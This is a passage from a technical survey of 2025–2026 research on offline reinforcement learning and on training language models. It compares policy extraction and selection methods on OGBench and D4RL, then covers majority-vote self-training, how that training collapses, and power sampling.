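Several studies from 2026 question whether the policy needs to learn from the values at all. Offline, a policy that drifts towards overrated actions gathers no experience that could correct the values. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a clone, froze it, and used separately learned values only to choose among its proposals. They tested this on 30 tasks from OGBench, a benchmark in which simulated robots have to reach different goals. These are the success rates with IQL's values:

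| Environment | Clone alone | Policy trained on the values | Frozen clone with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a large maze | 25% | 31% | 34% |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 7% | 19% | 50% |
| Ant with a football | 15% | 78% | 93% |
| Two cubes | 6% | 67% | 79% |
| Drawer, window and cube | 31% | 64% | 71% |
| 4×4 puzzle | 1% | 28% | 84% |
| Average | 14% | 48% | 68% |

On the puzzle, the clone almost always failed, but it could still propose the right actions, and ranking by value picked them out. The earlier calculation for a task that needs ten good segments in a row shows why selection can help so much. When half of the clone's proposals are good, it succeeds 0.1% of the time. With four proposals per choice and perfect ranking, each choice is good with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, and the whole task succeeds 52% of the time. The ranking is essential, since choosing at random among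 32 proposals did no better than the clone alone on the two-cube tasks.

Freezing the policy seems to matter less than selecting among several proposals. When Lin and colleagues added selection to the policy trained on the values, its success on the puzzle rose from 32% to 72%. The frozen clone reached 78%, but results varied between runs by more than this six-point difference. The frozen clone's advantage was also smaller against a policy trained by the gradient rule with another set of values. Averaged over the six environments, that policy scored 51% and the frozen clone with selection scored 57%.

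Too many proposals hurt performance, as in the microwave example. On the two-cube tasks, success was 5% with one proposal, 69% with two, 77% with four and 62% with 32. On the puzzle, the best number was 16. Changing the number of proposals requires no retraining, but finding the best number requires test runs.

Lin and colleagues also measured how often trained policies chose actions outside the region containing about 95% of the clone's actions. An advantage-weighted policy did so 31% of the time, and one that maximised values 17%. The higher figure doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that AWR stays within the data, because the region leaves out the clone's rarest actions. A rule that favours rare, good actions would leave the region even if it chose only actions found in the data.

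**Steering a clone with values.** A *flow model* produces an action by starting from random noise a₀ and moving it in small steps along a learned direction v. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a model as a plain clone and added the values only when it acted. At each step, their method estimates the finished action, â = a_t + (1 − t) · v, and adds the slope of its value to the direction:

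a_{t+δ} = a_t + δ · ( v + ∇Q(s, â)/β )

On 20 OGBench tasks, with the same value function for every method, this approach did slightly better than the best of five methods that train the policy on the values. Choosing the best of 16 proposals did slightly better still, but took far more computation. A variant that calculated the slope at the unfinished, noisy action found actions with even higher estimated values but performed badly, because it favoured actions whose values were overestimated. However, replacing IQL's value function with a stronger one greatly improved the steered clone.

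These results disagree with the 2024 ranking, in which the policy gradient usually beat sample-and-select. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that choosing among 32 proposals beat a policy trained on value gradients in every environment tested. The newer tests differ in ways that could matter. Their clones are flow models, which can represent several separate kinds of action, and some choose several actions at once. Training a flow model on values is difficult because either the gradient has to pass through all the model's steps or the model has to be reduced to a simpler one. *Expressive Value Learning for Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses selection for this reason, though it acknowledges that selection may not be the most effective rule.

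The two approaches can fail in different ways. In *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both on a small problem where all the recorded actions came from regions with poor rewards. A policy trained by the gradient rule followed an error in the learned reward, while choosing the best of 20 proposals improved on the data but stayed in the poor regions. Their method moves a few of the clone's proposals a limited number of steps up the slope, and found the region with high rewards.

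On OGBench's two-cube tasks, this method succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 29% for a gradient-trained policy. In a giant ant maze, it succeeded only 3% of the time, while an older method reached 26%. This method also learns its values differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of extraction. The number of steps needs tuning for each task, and Xu and colleagues say that data heavily skewed towards bad behaviour remains a limitation.

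### One improvement step or several

TD3+BC keeps the policy close to the recorded actions throughout training. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) instead train a chain of policies. Only the first is kept close to the data, and each later policy is kept close to the one before it.

Several small steps can lead somewhere that one large step cannot. Suppose an action has two parts, x and y, its value is −½(x² + 2y²), and the starting point is (1, 1). One step of size h leads to

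( 1/(1 + h), 1/(1 + 2h) )

Two steps of size 1 lead to (1/4, 1/9). A single step reaches x = 1/4 only if its size is h = 3, which gives y = 1/7, so no single step ends at the same point. Letting the policy move further from the data in one step therefore has a different effect from taking several steps that each keep it close to the latest policy.

Choi and colleagues tested chains on nine D4RL walking and running tasks. T is the total step size, which a chain of four policies divides equally. A larger T gives the values more influence.

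| Total step size T | TD3+BC | Chain of four |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| 2.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| 12 to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

With small steps, the two methods scored about the same. The chain's main advantage was that it worked across a much wider range of settings, though Choi and colleagues drew the boundaries between the ranges after seeing the results. The reason for the advantage is unclear. When they tied every later policy to the first one instead of to its predecessor, the average score was only 0.73 points higher than the normal chain's. The chain also changes how the values are learned, because its first policy takes a smaller step and supplies the actions for the value updates.

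Another of their tests conflicts with Park and colleagues' 2024 advice to always prefer the policy gradient to AWR. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah at T = 1.5, a single AWR step kept a high score, while the gradient rule and longer AWR chains failed. This result does not overturn Park and colleagues' ranking, because the same T does not produce equally large changes under the two rules, and they had tuned each rule separately for every amount of data. But their tuning relied on measured performance, which a strictly offline learner cannot obtain. If nobody can test the settings first, AWR may be the safer choice on good data, even if a well-tuned gradient rule would do better.

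## The same problem in language models

A language model's training text also mixes good work with bad. An online maths forum, for example, contains correct solutions, wrong ones and digressions, mostly ungraded. During pretraining, the model learns to predict each *token* (a word or part of one) from the text before it. If the text so far is the state and the next token is the action, this is unweighted behaviour cloning, and the result is a behaviour prior for text. Like any such clone, the model reproduces good and bad work in roughly the proportions found in its data.

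A prompt can change those proportions by selecting part of the mixture. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The model answered correctly 10.0% of the time, and 19.3% after reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. The trained version consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the pretrained model to begin with the word "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. The word works much like the positive tag in RECAP's robot training, but the researchers took it from a model that had already learned from rewards.

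A language model can also write new answers to any problem. The next state is the current text plus one more token, so practice needs no robot or simulator. The model is therefore not limited to a fixed dataset, but its new answers are ungraded, as the text in that dataset was.

### Copying solutions or marking attempts

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compare two ways to improve a pretrained model with n examples. A cloning method receives n correct solutions from an expert. A verification method receives n of the model's own attempts, both right and wrong, each marked for correctness, but no expert solutions.

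The score rewards speed as well as correctness. The model may write up to H tokens and earns 1 point for every token from the moment it reaches the right answer. With H = 1,000, a correct answer at token 300 scores about 700 and one at token 900 scores about 100.

With H tokens and n examples, the worst-case shortfall from the expert is at least H/√n for any cloning method and at most H/n for a simple verification method, ignoring constants and logarithms. If n grows in proportion to H, the gap between them grows like √H. With 10,000 tokens and 10,000 examples, cloning may fall 100 points short of the expert and verification 1. With 40,000 of each, cloning may fall 200 points short and verification still 1. Cloning's shortfall shrinks more slowly as n grows because this expert solves the same problem in many different ways. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning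 is also H/n.

The result depends on two properties of the pretrained model:

- **Heterogeneity.** Its solutions to the same problem must vary widely in score, for example because some are much longer than others. A clone has to learn this whole range of solutions without being told which ones are efficient.
- **Anti-concentration.** It must have a reasonable chance of beating its own average by a clear margin, which depends on the spread of its scores and on how far the expert may differ from it. A model that scores 100 half the time and 900 the other half passes easily. A model that scores 500 in 99% of attempts and 0 in the rest fails, because no attempt is much better than average, so marks have nothing better to point to.

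Setlur and colleagues tested the prediction on MATH, a set of competition problems, with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The clone learned from solutions that combined several wrong attempts with a correct one. The verification method sampled several answers from the original model and chose one using a verifier trained on graded attempts. It matched the clone with about an eighth of the tokens when both had 16,384 training examples, and with about a sixth of the data when both could write 4,096 tokens. It also beat s1, a model trained to imitate another company's reasoning traces, with the same amount of computation. But cloning did better on problems where the model's solutions varied little, partly because the verifier made mistakes.

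The large-scale test favours verification in one respect, because the verifier also helps when the model answers, while the clone works alone. The clone also benefited from feedback, since it learned from expert solutions already selected for ending correctly. The comparison therefore shows what grading the model's own attempts adds to a filtered set of good examples.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

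Marks require known answers or a reliable checker. *Majority-vote training* does without both:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem.
2. The most frequent final answer becomes the label.
3. Every answer that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. A reinforcement learning step makes the rewarded answers more likely.

Related methods reward confidence instead, for example the average log-probability of an answer's tokens.

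He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what one such step aims for. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the price of diverging from the current model. The best policy for that reward gives the majority answer with probability

p* = p · exp(1/β) / ( p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p )

This is the formula behind SkiP's weighted skills, with the vote in place of the classifier's score. Each complete step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). At β = 1, a probability of 40% becomes 64% after one step, 83% after two and 99% after five. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Real updates complete only part of a step, but if the majority answer stays the same and each update raises its probability, the model ends up always giving the answer it favoured at the start, an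 effect called sharpening.

To see the effect on single problems, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was right. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### Early gains and later collapse

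On a larger set of about 17,000 problems, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training with true answers on three mathematics benchmarks. Later, the model's answers became more consistent but less accurate. He and colleagues varied the temperature, batch size, number of samples and divergence penalty, but even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

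The form of the collapse depends on the reward. A reward that multiplies token probabilities favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003. Averaging the model's certainty over tokens removes this bias but encourages repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. With majority voting, the model can end up giving the same answer to every problem. In an experiment in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the same 1.7-billion-parameter model eventually answered "1" to nearly every problem. Its reward peaked while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is the share of problems whose answer is 1. Excluding the tokens of the final answer from the update reduced the collapse.

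He and colleagues trained on datasets of different sizes for 600 steps each. Training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of one test, without labels, also worked and improved results on a different test. They suggest that the model overfits to a few problems without changing its general behaviour much.

Even wrong votes could help. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its answers. After 100 steps the votes were always wrong, yet scores on two other benchmarks rose. Part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format, which a wrong label can reward as well as a right one. An earlier study cited by He and colleagues proposed format learning as the source of early improvements.

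The time until collapse may also indicate how much a model would gain from real rewards. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting generally improved more when trained with true answers. Measuring the collapse took 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs, and it predicted the gains better than the usual method of counting the problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. But the sample was small, and in the fastest version of the test the models fell into two groups, collapsing after 14 to 22 steps or after 112 to 195, so the correlation may partly reflect differences between model families. He et al. also describe the measure as needing no true answers, although they define collapse as the point where the rewards' agreement with the true rewards falls below 1%.

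### How collapse spreads between problems

The one-problem analysis cannot explain why more data makes collapse more likely, or why a model would give the same answer to unrelated problems. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) attributes both effects to the parameters that problems share.

In Ding's model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + in problem i are

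zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all of them, and λ is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, v could stand for a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. Each uᵢ receives a signal only when its own problem comes up, so it changes more slowly as N grows. The shared v receives a signal from every problem.

If half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, their effects on v cancel, but the votes are random, and a chance imbalance soon moves v slightly towards one answer. This makes that answer more likely in every problem, so it wins more votes and v moves further. The process slows as the model settles on an answer to each problem. With votes of three, a problem stops amplifying the movement of v once the model gives its favoured answer more than about 79% of the time. With few problems, each one reaches this point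 before v has moved far, but with many, v moves far enough to flip the minority of problems that lean the other way.

The critical number of problems is about

N_c ≈ 2.6 / ( λ² · ln( 0.096 / F ) ), with F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the initial probability of each problem's favoured answer, and 2.6 is a constant fitted to simulations. At λ = 0.1 and p = 0.62, this gives about 510 problems, and the simulated threshold was 536. Doubling λ reduces the number to about 130. Above the threshold, simulated accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of chance.

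Ding also trained a small transformer to compare sums of digits. A version built so that no parameter could shift all answers the same way never collapsed, and restoring such a parameter brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory did not reliably predict which networks would fail. Its best predictions were right in 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse. A bonus for balanced answers stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the simulated threshold may resemble the one He and colleagues found only by coincidence.

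### Why errors can cancel across problems

Shared parameters can also help the model. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, present the strongest evidence against judging majority voting one problem at a time. Using the same sampled answers, they calculated the update training would make with majority labels and the update it would make with true labels. After correcting for the random choice of problems, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, on five models.

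A single problem has little influence on the update. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

Suppose a share ε of B problems have wrong labels, and the errors are as large as the correct gradients. Let ρ_g be the average alignment between the correct gradients of different problems, and ρ_e the alignment between the errors. The misdirected part of the update, relative to the correct update, is then R, where

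R² = ε · ( 1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e ) / ( 1 + (B − 1)ρ_g )

Wilson and colleagues measured ρ_g at about 0.022 for problems with a correct majority, and ρ_e close to zero. With 30% wrong labels and unrelated errors, R is 0.21 for 256 problems and 0.04 for 10,000. If the errors were as aligned as the correct gradients, R would never fall below 0.3, however large the batch. The researchers confirmed the difference by changing true labels, and found that flipping 30% at random left the direction intact, while flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length destroyed it.

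A model can correct its answer to a problem without any evidence about that problem. If its votes on other problems are mostly right, the update strengthens methods that also work on this one. Similarly, in offline reinforcement learning, a label in one state can apply to another.

Training with true answers still ended ahead, so updates that agree at each checkpoint do not guarantee equally good training runs. The comparison also leaves out the problems where the model most needs correction, those on which all 16 sampled answers were wrong. True labels produce no update on these problems because every answer earns the same reward, but a vote among different wrong answers still produces one. Errors that start out unrelated may also become related during training, as happened with the model that answered "1" to everything.

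### Better answers without training

If majority voting mostly sharpens a model, a suitable sampling method might do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) draws whole answers with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the model's probability for the complete text and α = 4. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token separately. Suppose one answer starts with A and has probability 0.4, while two others start with B and have probability 0.3 each. At the matching temperature of 1/4, the model starts with B 84% of the time, because B is the likelier first token. Sampling in proportion to p⁴ makes it start with A 61% of the time, because A leads to the likeliest complete answer.

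Computing these probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible text. Karan and Du's algorithm instead rewrites an answer repeatedly from random positions, and tends to keep versions that the model finds more probable. It generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
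|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling used no labels, but it came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the reinforcement learning had not trained on. The pretrained model could evidently solve many problems that it usually got wrong. But most of the gain came from lowering the temperature. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) presents a version of power sampling that runs more than ten times faster.

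*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) has since changed the explanation for these gains. It found that practical algorithms mostly search for probable text rather than sample from p^α, and that a simpler search does nearly as well. On MATH-500, a recent power sampler raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 39.0% to 70.6%, while the simpler search, which repeatedly keeps the most probable of several partial answers, raised it to 70.0%. Training models to match p^α more closely improved an instruction-tuned Qwen model, but a weaker model did worse than with the approximate sampler, and the pretrained Qwen model began to give answers that were far too short.

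Sharpening can stop helping on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested a pretrained model on the 2024 AIME problems, where it scored 10.0% with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with power sampling and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. They then let the pretrained model write most of each answer, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning on all 120 problems. Using the pretrained model's first choice at those points, after the same opening word, recovered only about half of the gain. On these problems, much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from a small number of choices that the pretrained model did not favour.

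### Confident errors

Research from late 2026 has not removed this limit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide a vote's errors into two kinds. Sometimes the model's most common answer is right but loses by chance in a small sample. Drawing more answers fixes this. At other times the most common answer is wrong, and more samples only make the vote more likely to choose it, as in the earlier calculation with experts who are usually wrong. Their training method makes more cautious updates when a vote is close, and it matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It cannot detect a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin, because the votes look the same as when a correct answer does.

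Agreement and confidence can therefore make a model give its most likely answers more consistently. They can also improve its answers to problems it gets wrong, if it gets enough other problems right and its errors have little in common. But they provide no evidence against a misconception that affects many problems.

A model can sometimes produce better evidence by checking its answers. He et al. tested this on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model has to search for a solution but can check one with arithmetic, which it does more reliably, so the check adds information. A model that rewarded itself based on its checks improved from just above 60% to over 80%. In a comparison on pretrained models, this reward worked much better than one based on confidence. The method was still fragile, because the smaller pretrained model improved with only one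 of two wordings of the instruction to check.
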